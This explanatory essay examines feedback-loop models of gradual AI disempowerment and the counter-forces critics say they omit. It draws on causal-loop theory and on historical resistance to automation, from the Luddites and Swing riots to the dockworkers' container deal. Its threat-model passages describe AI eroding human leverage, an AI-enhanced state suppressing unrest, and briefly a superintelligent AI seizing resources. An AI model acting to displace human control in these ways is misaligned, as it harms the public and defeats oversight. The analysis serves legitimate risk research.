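# Counter-forces missing from feedback maps of AI disempowerment

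## Feedback maps, balancing loops and human leverage

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a sudden takeover. Some researchers describe it with feedback maps, which are diagrams or written accounts of how variables such as employment and political influence affect one another in loops. In the central, self-amplifying loop, delegating work or decisions to AI systems weakens people's influence, which makes further delegation easier. Critics reply that the maps leave out counter-forces, meaning anything that slows, stops or reverses delegation, such as angry voters or the price of electricity. The dispute is over whether these counter-forces, once added to the maps, change the eventual outcome or only how fast society reaches it.

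Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. In their account, AI that does the work better or more cheaply removes this dependence and weakens people's ability to steer. Companies and governments that keep people in charge lose ground to those that do not, so this can happen without anyone intending it or any AI seizing power. The loss spreads from one system to the next because economic power shapes policy and culture, which can then favour replacing more people. They think limits on AI would probably be only stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the more reason people have to get round it. In the scenario they describe, people eventually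 can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps not even enough to keep themselves alive, and the loss is effectively irreversible.

The argument rests on human leverage, which is people's power to change outcomes because others need their work, votes, money or consent. The need matters more than the legal right. A union can keep its right to strike long after strikes have stopped harming the employer. Kulveit and colleagues put the US labour share, the part of national income paid to people for work, at around 60% for over a century, and consumer spending at around 70% of GDP. Neither figure measures leverage directly, since badly organised workers can earn a large share and still be unable to change anything, but together they give a rough idea of how much the American economy still needs people as workers and customers. States also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and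 officials. Kulveit and colleagues draw a comparison with rentier states, which live largely on oil or similar revenue, depend less on their citizens and can pay for the loyalty of elites and the army.

### How to read a feedback map

A formally drawn feedback map is a causal loop diagram, which Ford (2019) defines in the *System Dynamics Review* as a tool for representing closed loops of cause and effect. Its variables are quantities that can rise or fall. In *Thinking in Systems* (2008), Donella Meadows leaves direction out of the labels, using "protest" rather than "growing protest", for example, because the same loop can run in either direction. The variables are linked by arrows, each with a sign. A plus means that the effect moves in the same direction as the cause, and a minus means that it moves in the opposite direction. If more job loss leads to more protest, the link is a plus,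 regardless of whether the change is good or bad.

Every arrow in a feedback map is a claim about causation. In The Systems Thinker's *Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams*, John Sterman gives the example of ice cream sales and murders, which both rise in hot weather. An arrow from one to the other would imply that a city could cut its murder rate by eating less ice cream. He also warns against arrows that could carry either sign. A higher price raises revenue per unit but usually reduces the number of units sold, so the mapmaker should draw two separate paths from price to revenue. The same problem comes up constantly in maps of AI. For example, delegation can remove jobs from an occupation and also make its product cheap enough that customers buy much more of it.

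A chain of arrows that returns to its starting point is a loop. A loop with an odd number of minus links is a balancing loop, which counteracts a change in any of its variables. A loop with an even number, including zero, is a reinforcing loop, which amplifies the change. The rule works because each minus link reverses the direction of a change, and two reversals cancel. Sterman calls counting the fast way, but people mislabel links and miscount signs, so he prefers the slower method of picking any variable, imagining that it rises a little, and following the effect all the way around the loop.

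### Two loops, link by link

The leverage loop is the core of the disempowerment thesis:

*delegation → (−) human leverage → (+) resistance → (−) delegation*

Suppose a hospital hands its billing to an AI system. It needs fewer clerks, and those who remain can no longer stop the bills by walking out, so the link from delegation to human leverage is negative. Resistance here means whatever people do that makes further delegation harder, such as strikes, refusals and votes. The link from leverage to resistance is positive, because a threat that would disrupt nothing doesn't hinder delegation. Resistance makes delegation slower and more expensive, so the last link is negative. With two negative links, the loop is reinforcing. More delegation reduces leverage, which weakens resistance and allows still more delegation. When the hospital later automates appointments, it meets less opposition than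 it did over billing.

The same loop also amplifies change in the other direction, so the diagram does not imply that society must keep delegating more. If the hospital brings clerks back, their leverage recovers, resistance grows and delegation falls further.

The protest loop has four links:

*delegation → (+) job loss → (+) protest → (+) restrictions → (−) delegation*

Suppose call centres hand their work to AI. Staff lose their jobs, they and their families protest, the legislature gives every customer a right to speak to a person, and call centres delegate less than they otherwise would have. This loop is balancing because it has one minus link. It would not push delegation down to zero, because as the restrictions take effect, job losses fall, protest fades, and so does the pressure to keep the restrictions.

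Sterman holds that every balancing loop has a goal, the state it corrects towards, and that a mapmaker should write down the goal and ask who sets it. In the protest loop, the goal is the amount of job loss the public will tolerate. Such goals can change, so if people grow used to higher unemployment, the loop can work exactly as before and still settle at a higher level of delegation.

The two loops push delegation in opposite directions, and their signs do not show which is stronger. *A Brief Visit to the Systems Zoo*, the second chapter of Meadows's book, illustrates this with world population, where births form a reinforcing loop and deaths form a balancing one. At the 2007 rates of 21 births and 9 deaths per 1,000 people, the population would more than double within sixty years. With the same birth rate but 30 deaths per 1,000, it would shrink, although the diagram would be identical.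 If the rates change over time, the dominant loop can change too.

Meadows also holds that any physical quantity growing exponentially must eventually meet a balancing loop, because nothing physical grows forever in a finite environment. This offers critics of the disempowerment maps only a little comfort, because the growth may stop too late. An epidemic ends when the virus runs out of people to infect. Delegation must also stop growing once people have no work or decisions left to hand over, but by then the disempowerment would be complete.

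### Loops, brakes and shocks

Many counter-forces form no loop. In a heated house in winter, the thermostat and furnace form a balancing loop. The thermostat turns the furnace on when the room falls below the setting and off when the room reaches it, so a colder room gets more heat. Insulation slows the escape of heat but adds no protection as the room gets colder. In the model house of *A Brief Visit to the Systems Zoo*, a room without a furnace drifts towards the outdoor temperature, and better insulation only slows the drift. Opening a window for five minutes is a shock. The temperature drops, but after the window closes, the room goes back to where it was heading.

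The protest loop works like the thermostat, because more delegation brings more protest. A brake works like insulation. It slows delegation but does not get stronger as delegation proceeds. A law that made every public agency wait six months before handing a task to AI would be a brake, since the wait would be the same for the thousandth task as for the first. A week-long outage at a large AI provider would be a shock. Firms would call people in to cover, but once the service returned, the old incentives would lead them to delegate again. A simple test for a balancing loop is whether doubling delegation would make the counter-force stronger.

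A shock can create a balancing loop, as when a legislature responds to a fatal accident by setting up an inspectorate whose budget grows with the use of AI. A shock can also have lasting effects if counter-forces prevail only below some threshold level of delegation. A large enough drop in delegation could bring society back below that threshold, where the leverage loop would work in people's favour.

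Brakes matter more than the insulation example suggests. Meadows argues that slowing a reinforcing loop is usually more powerful than strengthening the balancing loops that oppose it, because slower growth gives those loops time to act. Insulation alone doesn't change the final temperature, but on a very cold night a furnace may need it to keep up.

### A loop steadies only what it responds to

A thermostat regulates the temperature and leaves the fuel bill unregulated. On a cold night the bill goes up precisely because the thermostat works.

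*Decoding the Black Box* (Tallam, 2025) applies Meadows's feedback loops to AI governance and gives regular audits as an example of a balancing loop, in which auditors find bias in a model's outputs, engineers adjust the model, and the bias shrinks. This loop doesn't respond to how many decisions the model makes, so a bank could pass every audit while letting the model decide every loan.

Accidents raise the same difficulty. More delegation may cause more accidents, which lead to safety rules, which reduce accidents. If the rules work by making the AI safer, this loop limits accidents but not delegation, and may even increase delegation because buyers trust a safe product. If the rules instead require a person to take the decision back, they feed back to reduce delegation. Politicians could call either kind of rule AI safety regulation, but only the second kind would be a counter-force.

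One balancing loop can also weaken the signal that another depends on. Generous income support for people who lose their work reduces hardship, and probably protest, while delegation continues. Kulveit and colleagues see a further drawback, because a government that distributes AI-generated wealth to its citizens and no longer relies on taxes from their work gains leverage over them and needs them less.

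### Loop strength and delay

A loop's strength is how much it responds to a given change. In Meadows's model, a room with its thermostat set at 18°C levels off slightly below that, because heat keeps leaking out while the furnace replaces it. On a very cold night in a leaky house, the room cools even with the furnace at full power. The thermostat still works, but the heating loop has passed its breakdown point, where it can no longer offset the effects of other loops. A labour inspectorate with staff for a hundred cases a year would also have a breakdown point, because it would handle a hundred cases whether employers automated a thousand jobs or a million.

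A balancing loop's strength is hard to judge while it is inactive, and Meadows notes that some stay inactive for long periods, like the emergency cooling system of a nuclear plant. Weak pushback against AI today is therefore poor evidence that a strong response is missing, though it is no evidence that one exists.

Delay is the time between a change and the response it causes. Suppose the heat from the furnace took an hour to reach the room. The room would keep cooling for an hour after the furnace came on and keep warming for an hour after it shut off, so the temperature would swing above and below 18°C instead of settling. A delay matters more when the quantity is changing quickly. If delegation doubled every year and restrictions took three years to arrive, delegation would by then be eight times the level that prompted them.

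Delays also add up. Meadows describes a car dealer who averages five days of sales before she reacts, spreads her correction over three days, and then waits five days for delivery. A single 10% rise in demand makes her stock swing repeatedly. Politics has similar delays. Statisticians need time to register job loss, legislators to agree on a bill, and agencies to enforce it. Reacting faster can make the swings worse, as it does when the dealer corrects her stock over two days instead of three. When she takes six days, they largely die away.

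However, the dealer can recover from an empty lot. Meadows warns that when a system has a threshold of irreversible damage, overlong delays lead to overshoot and collapse. Delegation could be such a system if the leverage loop is strong, since people might lose the means to enforce a restriction while they waited for it.

### Five questions for every counter-force

Signs on a diagram settle none of this, so each counter-force has to answer the same five questions.

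1. What does it respond to? The protest loop responds to job loss, so delegation that takes over decisions without dismissing anyone would not set it off.
2. Who acts? The arrow from protest to restrictions stands for legislators, who may prefer to offer compensation, or nothing.
3. How strongly? A restriction with wide exemptions may reduce delegation by much less than the protest behind it would suggest.
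4. How late? The comparison that counts is between the delay and the speed at which delegation is growing.
5. Does it need human leverage to work? Strikes work on employers who need the strikers, and protest works on governments that need consent or fear unrest. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to erode both needs, in part because a state with advanced AI might predict and shut down unrest before it had any effect. A shortage of electricity, by contrast, would slow delegation even in a country where nobody's vote counted.

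## What the published disempowerment maps leave out

The leverage loop is one of many loops in accounts of gradual disempowerment, and nearly all the others are reinforcing too. Kulveit and colleagues describe theirs in prose, system by system, without marking the links as positive or negative. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, does the same for a related idea, the accumulative hypothesis, in which many lesser harms from AI wear down society's resilience until a shock sets off a collapse with no recovery. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, allow for a society that keeps running, and even grows richer, while people lose the ability to steer it.

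### Loops in the economy, culture and the state

The competition that drives delegation to AI in the account by Kulveit and colleagues is a reinforcing loop. A firm gains by handing its investment or supply decisions to AI, and as rivals catch up, it has a reason to hand over more. States face a similar race in defence and economic planning. Employers also have a constant reason to prefer AI, because they owe a human worker a minimum wage, safe conditions and social security contributions, but almost nothing comparable for an AI system.

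Another of their loops, anticipatory disinvestment, can start before AI is able to do the work at all:

*expected automation → (−) investment in human skills → (+) human skills → (−) delegation → (+) expected automation*

Suppose a hospital expects AI to read its scans within ten years and stops training radiologists. Ten years later, it has too few radiologists and must rely on the AI, even if it is worse than promised. The loop has two minus links, so it is reinforcing, and the forecast helps bring about the outcome it predicted.

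Kasirzadeh describes two further economic loops. People and firms with the resources to adapt to AI gain most from it, which gives them more resources to keep adapting. In financial markets, trading algorithms react faster than people can to market signals, including those that other algorithms have just produced, so one price swing can set off a larger one.

In culture, AI output ends up in the data that later systems learn from. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, an emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts became training data. A few lines of prompting could then push models from other companies into similar behaviour. The harm was small, but the persona had spread partly because machines reproduce it easily. Network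 effects create a more familiar loop. As more conversation and entertainment passes through AI, people who avoid AI miss more, so fewer of them keep avoiding it. Kasirzadeh adds a loop in which one successful attempt at manipulation leaves a person more vulnerable to the next.

Kulveit and colleagues begin their account of the state with taxes. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to invest in its citizens' skills, and less skilled citizens pay less tax, which makes the government more dependent on AI. A similar loop could form in law if AI systems draft statutes too complex for people to follow, because citizens and even oversight boards would then need more AI to understand them.

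Kasirzadeh's main political loop is about surveillance:

*surveillance → (+) resistance → (+) surveillance*

When governments watch their citizens more closely, citizens resist, and governments respond by watching them even more closely, which eventually weakens democratic institutions. Resistance helps keep this loop going. In the protest loop described earlier, protest led legislators to restrict AI, but here resistance leads officials to use more of it. Anyone who adds protest to a map as a counter-force therefore has to say which response to expect, and from what kind of government.

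### Links that can carry either sign

In an appendix, Kulveit and colleagues also describe six links among the economy, culture and the state, one in each direction between each pair. Companies shape culture through advertising and media ownership, and politics through lobbying and donations. Governments set the rules for markets and decide what schools teach. Culture affects how people vote and what they buy, and a new cultural stigma might cripple an industry's ability to recruit. Public pressure can lead to reform or, in extreme cases, revolution.

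None of these six links has a fixed sign. For example, the two links between the economy and the state form a balancing loop if the legislature reins in an industry that has grown powerful, but a reinforcing loop if the industry uses its money to obtain laws that help it grow further. Kulveit and colleagues draw on this ambiguity when they argue that the links between systems operate regardless of human values and can do harm as easily as good. They cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its wealth to influence both policy and public attitudes. The same example also supports their critics, because many governments did eventually tax and restrict tobacco heavily, though after a very long delay.

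Sterman advised drawing two separate paths when an arrow could carry either sign. Kulveit and colleagues don't split these arrows, and instead argue in the text that the harmful direction will tend to prevail. Their account therefore spells out the reinforcing loops but leaves the balancing ones mostly implied.

A flowchart leaves less room for feedback of either kind. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses flowcharts for six catastrophic risks, including gradual loss of control. Chin names a hazard, such as a dangerous capability in a model, the event it could lead to and the resulting harm, then traces the steps between them to show where to intervene. Chin recognises that feedback loops can make a risk non-linear, such as when a small disruption cascades through a tightly optimised supply chain, but defines a pathway as a progression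 from a source to an end point.

Chin also classes political instability after mass unemployment as a second-order risk, meaning a harm that follows from another harm. Kasirzadeh treats unrest similarly. In her 2040 scenario, a cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents, markets crash, and protests and riots make recovery harder. Such unrest could do damage, but it could also frighten employers or legislators into delegating less. A map that records unrest only as damage cannot show that effect.

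### Jedlička's criticism

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the complaint most directly. He writes that feedback in the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues takes "exclusively the form of positive feedback", meaning reinforcing loops. He thinks both accounts lean towards technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. He also thinks their systems approach leaves little room for conflict or collective action, so they depict society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

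Jedlička's list of missing mechanisms begins with interpretation. People respond to what they believe about a situation, and even false beliefs can have real effects, as when customers bring down a sound bank by withdrawing their money in a panic. He argues that when a company lays people off, whether the public blames AI matters more than whether AI was the cause. A counter-force that responds to belief could be much stronger than actual job losses from AI would suggest, or much weaker if employers persuade people that something else is to blame.

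People have to organise for their beliefs to change anything on a large scale, which Jedlička discusses as mobilisation. He expects people who lose work or autonomy to form movements against AI, and he thinks they may organise better than earlier displaced workers did because many of them are highly skilled professionals. He also expects employees, suppliers and entrepreneurs whose income depends on AI to oppose these movements. These opponents would grow in number as delegation to AI increased, and they would defend further delegation, so mobilisation adds both a balancing loop and a reinforcing loop to the map.

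Jedlička thinks differences between political regimes make a single worldwide outcome less likely. The European Union has stricter AI laws and a tradition of protecting workers, the Chinese Communist Party can control both the use of AI and what people hear about it, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would be global and permanent, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it. These differences could make the same feedback loop strong in one country and weak in another. They can also have opposing effects. Jedlička suggests that European social protection may absorb the shock of job losses and ease social tension, which would also weaken the protest loop.

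Reactance is the urge to restore a freedom that a person believes is under threat. An AI carer that monitored someone's meals and bedtime might provoke it, and if stricter control provoked more refusal, the result would be a balancing loop. But reactance depends on people noticing the threat, and in gradual disempowerment they often might not. Someone who keeps receiving good advice from an AI system and following it may never feel that anyone has taken a choice away.

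Two more of Jedlička's mechanisms, attachment and lock-in, can work in AI's favour. For attachment, he cites a 2026 experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort while separated from their mothers. If adults become attached to AI companions, some may campaign to keep them. Lock-in occurs when early choices become hard to reverse, as Britain's choice of railway gauge did in the nineteenth century. It could make society's dependence on AI permanent, though it could also entrench an early restriction on AI.

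The social singularity in Jedlička's title is a break in social life, caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, that is large enough to change how AI develops. It could happen before the technology arrives, or prevent it from arriving. If he is right, delay may matter less than the maps suggest, because people can respond to harm they foresee as well as to harm they have suffered. But the same expectations also drive anticipatory disinvestment. A confident forecast that AI will replace accountants might lead accountants to protest, and it would also persuade students to train for something else. Jedlička does not say how to tell which effect would be larger.

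### How far the criticism holds

The word "exclusively" is wrong if taken literally. Kulveit and colleagues describe several balancing loops that have protected people in the past. Cultural practices that badly harmed their communities tended to disappear because those communities lost out to others. Societies slowly developed what the paper calls cultural antibodies to spam, online radicalisation and social media addiction. The Sydney episode also led to a correction, as AI companies now usually modify their public models to keep the persona from returning. But that correction addresses embarrassing behaviour and doesn't limit how much people delegate.

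Kulveit and colleagues mention these protections to argue that AI would weaken them. An ideology that ruins its believers would no longer die out if AI systems could spread it without them. New forms of manipulation may appear faster than people learn to recognise them. Kulveit and colleagues also consider the objection that the economy, culture and the state could keep one another in check, and reply that all three face the same incentives to replace people. They add that using one system to restrain another can shift the burden onto the system doing the restraining.

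Kasirzadeh's account includes vaguer balancing forces. Her graph of accumulating risk zigzags upwards, and she explains the dips as possible local recoveries. She writes that society's capacity for self-correction shrinks as disruptions accumulate, which implies that it had such a capacity. In a footnote, she asks what early warnings might show that a system is close to the point where negative feedback can no longer contain an escalating process. She describes a world without effective counterbalances only in the opposing scenario, where a superintelligent AI seizes resources and each gain helps it seize more. She never says which people or institutions carry out the self-correction in her own scenario, how strong it is, or what determines how fast it weakens.

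A milder version of Jedlička's criticism holds up. Both accounts explain how reinforcing loops work in far more detail than how balancing loops would fail. Kulveit and colleagues, for example, dismiss strikes and boycotts in a single sentence, on the grounds that AI would replace workers and consumers would have less money. Jedlička sometimes makes the milder criticism himself. He concedes that Kulveit and colleagues discuss conflict, though only peripherally, on the assumption that a state with AI-enhanced security forces would prevent revolution.

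Jedlička's own mechanisms lack the same kind of detail. He doesn't estimate how strong they are or how long they take to have an effect, and he leaves it to future research to determine under what conditions each becomes decisive. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual disempowerment story for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed uprising might entrench the existing order for decades.

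### Three kinds of omission

A counter-force can be missing from a map for different reasons, and each calls for a different reply. It is *unseen* if the mapmakers never mention it as something that could slow delegation, even if they thought of it. It is *outside the map's scope* if the method or an assumption excludes it. It is *rejected by argument* if the mapmakers name it and give a reason to expect it to fail. The table applies these categories to the account by Kulveit and colleagues.

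| Counter-force | Kind of omission | Treatment in the account |
|---|---|---|
| Checks and balances between systems | Rejected by argument | Systems can weaken one another as well as restrain one another |
| Strikes and boycotts | Rejected by argument | AI can replace strikers, and consumers have less money to withhold |
| Protest and revolt | Rejected by argument | A state with advanced AI could stop unrest before it had any effect |
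| Regulation | Rejected by argument | Firms evade costly rules, and countries without such rules pull ahead |
| Learned caution about new technology | Rejected by argument | AI changes culture faster than people learn |
| Differences between countries | Rejected by argument | Countries that hold back lose economic power to those that don't |
| Demand for human-made culture | Rejected by argument | AI is cheaper and more personal, so human creators may keep only niche markets |
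| Falling wages that make people cheaper to hire | Outside the map's scope | A simplified wage model fixes the time to full automation in advance |
| Opposition based on what people expect of AI | Unseen | Expectations discourage training and speed up delegation |
| Reactance | Unseen | No mention |
| Liability costs | Unseen | No mention |
| AI failures that return work to people | Unseen | No mention |
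| Limits of energy and capital | Unseen | Scarce energy appears as something people lose to AI |

Some of these labels are debatable. The wage model is only an illustration, in which the share of tasks that AI cannot do falls to zero within a set time. Wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Because the timing is an input, cheaper human labour cannot slow automation in the model, even if it would in a real economy. If the early rise in wages is realistic, any counter-force that responds to falling wages would start late. Energy is a similar case. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems could outbid people for energy, land and raw materials. The same scarcity would raise the cost of running AI, but they don't examine that effect.

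The omissions in the other two accounts are mostly due to scope. Kasirzadeh leaves modelling how feedback shifts to later work. She mentions liability in a survey of ways to govern risk, as something companies try to avoid by managing risks well, but it has no part in her scenario. Chin's pathways are meant to help people find places to intervene, so the remedies come from outside the flowchart. One purpose of such a flowchart is to prompt legislators to react, so the fact that they might react does not refute it.

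The table also shows little overlap between Jedlička's list and what Kulveit and colleagues overlooked. They had already considered mobilisation and differences between countries and argued against both. Of his four main mechanisms, only reactance and interpretation are unseen, and interpretation is only partly so because anticipatory disinvestment also depends on what people expect. The other unseen counter-forces are mostly costs and physical limits, which Jedlička doesn't list among the missing mechanisms either. He credits technological determinism with drawing attention to hard limits such as energy, and leaves economic and legal perspectives to others.

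Kulveit and colleagues give reasons for rejecting counter-forces, but they could still be wrong. If firms evade rules because compliance is expensive, a rule that is cheap to follow might last. They also say that limits on AI will work much less well unless many countries adopt them. Success would then depend on international agreement, but this doesn't show that agreement is impossible. Their arguments about strikes and revolt describe a late stage, when employers have good substitutes for workers and governments can predict unrest. Those arguments are weaker for the years before that, when people still have leverage. Kulveit and colleagues list as an open research question where the tipping points lie beyond which human influence is critically compromised. Without an answer, their arguments cannot rule out that counter-forces would act in time.

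## What machine-breaking and later resistance to automation achieved

Kulveit and colleagues expect strikes and revolts to fail once AI can replace strikers and predict unrest. In earlier centuries, employers still needed most of their workers and governments rarely saw a riot coming, so the record from those years shows what resistance can do under fairly good conditions. Most of the evidence here comes from four groups: the Luddites of 1811–1812, the English farm labourers who rioted from 1830, the West Coast dockworkers who negotiated a deal over containers in 1960, and the voters of recent decades whose jobs were exposed to industrial robots.

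Resistance can slow the adoption of a machine, or it can win money or political rights while the machine spreads. It is a counter-force to delegation only when it slows adoption. Political rights still matter to the disempowerment thesis, because a person who gains a vote gains leverage even if the machine stays.

### The Luddites

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the name of a fictional leader, Ned Ludd. The attacks began in Nottinghamshire in 1811 and reached Yorkshire and Lancashire the next year. War had cut off export markets, food was expensive and wages were falling. Nottinghamshire's stocking frames were about two centuries old, and knitters complained that employers used them to make shoddy goods with untrained, badly paid labour. In Yorkshire, the croppers, skilled men who finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, attacked frames that did the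 same job and had existed for about a generation. Since the machines differed so much in age, the timing of the riots probably depended more on hardship than on how new the technology was.

The state sided with the owners. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties, and the authorities hanged 17 men after trials at York in January 1813. A few Nottinghamshire employers raised wages for a while, but shearing frames and power looms kept spreading. Jedlička, who cites the Luddites as a precedent for resistance to AI, concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived.

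The historian Eric Hobsbawm gave a more generous reading in his 1952 essay *The Machine Breakers*, calling the practice "collective bargaining by riot". Workers who could not legally form a union could still smash an employer's property until he paid them more. By that standard, the temporary wage rises were a success for the knitters, to whom the survival of the machines was secondary. The croppers did want to get rid of the frames, and they failed.

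### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Threshing, the beating of grain from its husks, provided up to half of an English farm labourer's winter income. A horse-driven threshing machine raised output per worker about fivefold, and a water-driven one tenfold. Andrew Meikle invented the machine in 1786, but early models were expensive and unreliable, and farmers only began buying them faster after 1810. The Swing riots started in Kent in August 1830, after poor harvests and about 20 years after adoption sped up. They spread quickly, with more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties. Labourers burned haystacks, broke machines, extorted money and food, and sent threatening letters signed by a mythical Captain Swing.

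Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They used newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to count the machines in 9,674 parishes, then matched the counts to records of unrest. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with one. This gap could understate the machines' effect, because farmers who feared a riot may have avoided buying one, or overstate it, because some other feature of a parish may have encouraged both machines and unrest.

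They therefore looked for something that affected where the machines went but had no other connection to rioting, and chose soil. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers mostly grew on lighter soils, so parishes with heavy clay had fewer machines. Before 1830, clay parishes had been no more or less riotous than others. Using soil to predict the number of machines, they estimated that each additional machine led to about 6.5 more riots, compared with about 0.4 in the ordinary regression.

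The larger figure, 6.5 riots per recorded machine, is hard to take literally because the records miss most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised a thresher in only 36 of them. If the records included about one machine in nine everywhere, the figure would fall to roughly 0.7 riots per actual machine. This rough estimate is still more than twice the average of 0.3 riots per parish.

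The effect also depended on whether labourers had other ways to make a living. In the half of parishes nearer to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the other half. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons where labourers had kept a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth treat these comparisons as suggestive, since the soil method loses power in smaller samples. If the pattern is real, the protest loop responds more strongly to job loss when people have no alternative. It would stay weak while people displaced by AI found other work, and could strengthen abruptly if AI closed off several occupations at once.

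The army put the riots down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, though most of the condemned were not executed. The effect on the machines is less certain. Rioters attacked 514 of them in the second half of 1830 alone. In *Captain Swing* (1969), Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale, and that the labourers had been far more effective machine-breakers than the Luddites. An earlier working paper by Caprettini and Voth, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, similarly reports that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas hit by the riots. The abstract and conclusions of the published article omit that finding, so it deserves less weight than the finding that machines caused riots. Farmers did eventually mechanise threshing, so at best the riots delayed it by some decades, which could be the rest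 of a thresher's working life.

### Who got the vote

The riots may also have changed Parliament. In 1830, at most 3% of the English population could vote, the growing industrial cities outside London had almost no seats, and some nearly deserted villages had two. The Whigs, one of the two main parliamentary factions, proposed a reform bill that would move seats to the cities and extend the vote to more property owners. The prime minister, Earl Grey, described his aim as "reforming to preserve, and not to overthrow". The bill passed its first major vote in the House of Commons in March 1831 by 302 to 301. Grey then had the king call an election, which became in effect a referendum on reform.

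Most of the riots fell between the general elections of 1830 and 1831, so Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, could compare the two elections. For each of 244 English constituencies, they counted the riots within 10 kilometres and measured the share of seats won by Whigs and their Radical allies, allowing for how the constituency had voted before. Each additional riot within that distance raised the reformers' share by 0.47 percentage points, while riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no clear effect. The same riots had no clear link to the results of the 1830 election, which took place before the unrest peaked. If rioting had just been more common in places that already favoured reform, there would have been a link.

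The reformers' overall share rose from 42.9% to 56.6%. Aidt and Franck estimate that the riots alone would have raised it to 48.1%. They describe this as about half of the increase, but 5.2 points out of 13.7 is closer to two-fifths. Their other methods give effects two to five times as large. One of these methods uses travel time from Sevenoaks, the Kentish village where the riots began, because the unrest spread along the roads.

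Aidt and Franck's later paper, *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize*, makes the riots look less decisive. It examines how individual members voted on the bill in March 1831, before the election. Petitions and peaceful meetings influenced them most, violence in towns had some influence, and rural violence had none. This and the earlier result can both be true, because most members did not live in the constituencies they represented, whereas the voters who went to the polls a few weeks later had seen the riots themselves.

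Either way, the labourers gained little. The Great Reform Act of 1832 roughly doubled the electorate, to between 4% and 6% of the population, but excluded farm labourers. The riots had helped to win the vote for shopkeepers and tenant farmers, some of whom the rioters had targeted. In 1834, the reformed Parliament replaced the old system of poor relief, on which many labourers depended, with a harsher one based on workhouses.

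This complicates any arrow from protest to human leverage on a feedback map. A government frightened by protest can make concessions to a group whose support it wants, which may not include the protesters.

### Did rulers decide which machines spread?

The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *The Technology Trap* (2019) that Britain's machine-breakers lost because the state had become willing to use troops against them. For centuries, in his account, European rulers often blocked labour-saving machines because they feared riots and had little to gain from the machines. British governments changed sides during the eighteenth century because manufacturers had gained political influence and a country that held machines back risked losing trade, and eventually wars, to its rivals. Countries face a similar pressure in the disempowerment maps, where those that restrict AI fall behind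 those that don't.

Hobsbawm and Rudé's account of the Swing riots suggests that machine-breaking could work even when rulers opposed it. Whigs and Tories agreed that the government should repress the riots by force, and rulers were no kinder to the labourers than they had been to the Luddites, yet the use of threshing machines declined. Part of the reason may be that farms were harder to protect than mills. A mill owner could post armed guards around one building, but a farmer's barns and haystacks stood in open fields, among the people whose winter work he had taken away, and soldiers could not watch every barn after they had ended the rising.

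Economic historians also have a rival explanation in which rulers play little part. In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), Robert Allen argues that British wages were high relative to the cost of capital and coal, so machines that paid for themselves in Britain would have lost money elsewhere. Cheap labour might also explain the slow return of threshing machines, since a farmer surrounded by unemployed labourers has little need to save labour. Caprettini and Voth mention an Oxfordshire farmer who had so many hands "thrown upon him" that he set men to dig with spades instead of ploughing. They cite this as evidence that the threat of protest discouraged labour-saving methods, but he could just as well have done it because labour was cheap.

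Separating the two explanations would require comparing places with similar wages but different rulers. Without that comparison, Frey's argument is most convincing for the textile mills, where the state could protect the machines it favoured. It is weaker for technology spread across thousands of exposed places. AI is more like the mills in this respect, because it runs mostly in large, guarded data centres.

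### A price for the container

Dockworkers on the US West Coast were in a much stronger position when shipping containers arrived. Their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union, could close every major port from San Diego to Seattle. The shipping line Matson sent its first containers from San Francisco to Hawaii in 1958. In October 1960, before containers had displaced many workers, the union and the employers' association signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement.

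The employers gained the freedom to introduce machinery and drop rules that required more men than a job needed. In return, they promised not to lay off fully registered dockworkers because of the machines, and paid about $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. The government took little part, sending no troops and passing no special law, although federal labour law had protected the union's right to bargain since 1935.

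The agreement removed the main obstacle to containers, which was the dockworkers' ability to refuse them. It did not slow the adoption of containers and was not meant to. Because the employers owed a fixed annual sum, moving one more container did not increase what they paid. In New York, by contrast, employers from 1960 owed dockworkers a royalty on each ton they moved by container. The total owed under such a royalty rises with container use, so it forms a balancing loop, though one far too weak to make containers unprofitable.

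The guarantee covered only men already on the register, not casual workers or the young people who would have joined the docks a decade later. For the registered men, the bargain protected leverage as well as income. Dock employment eventually shrank, but each remaining worker handled far more cargo, and a long strike in 1971 showed that dockworkers could still stop it. Delegation left a smaller group in control of a bottleneck, whereas the leverage loop implies that it should weaken those who resist it. This outcome is possible only while people are still needed to run the machines.

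### Robots and the radical right

Industrial robots have provoked nothing like the Swing riots, but researchers have found that they affect how people vote. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) covers voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015.

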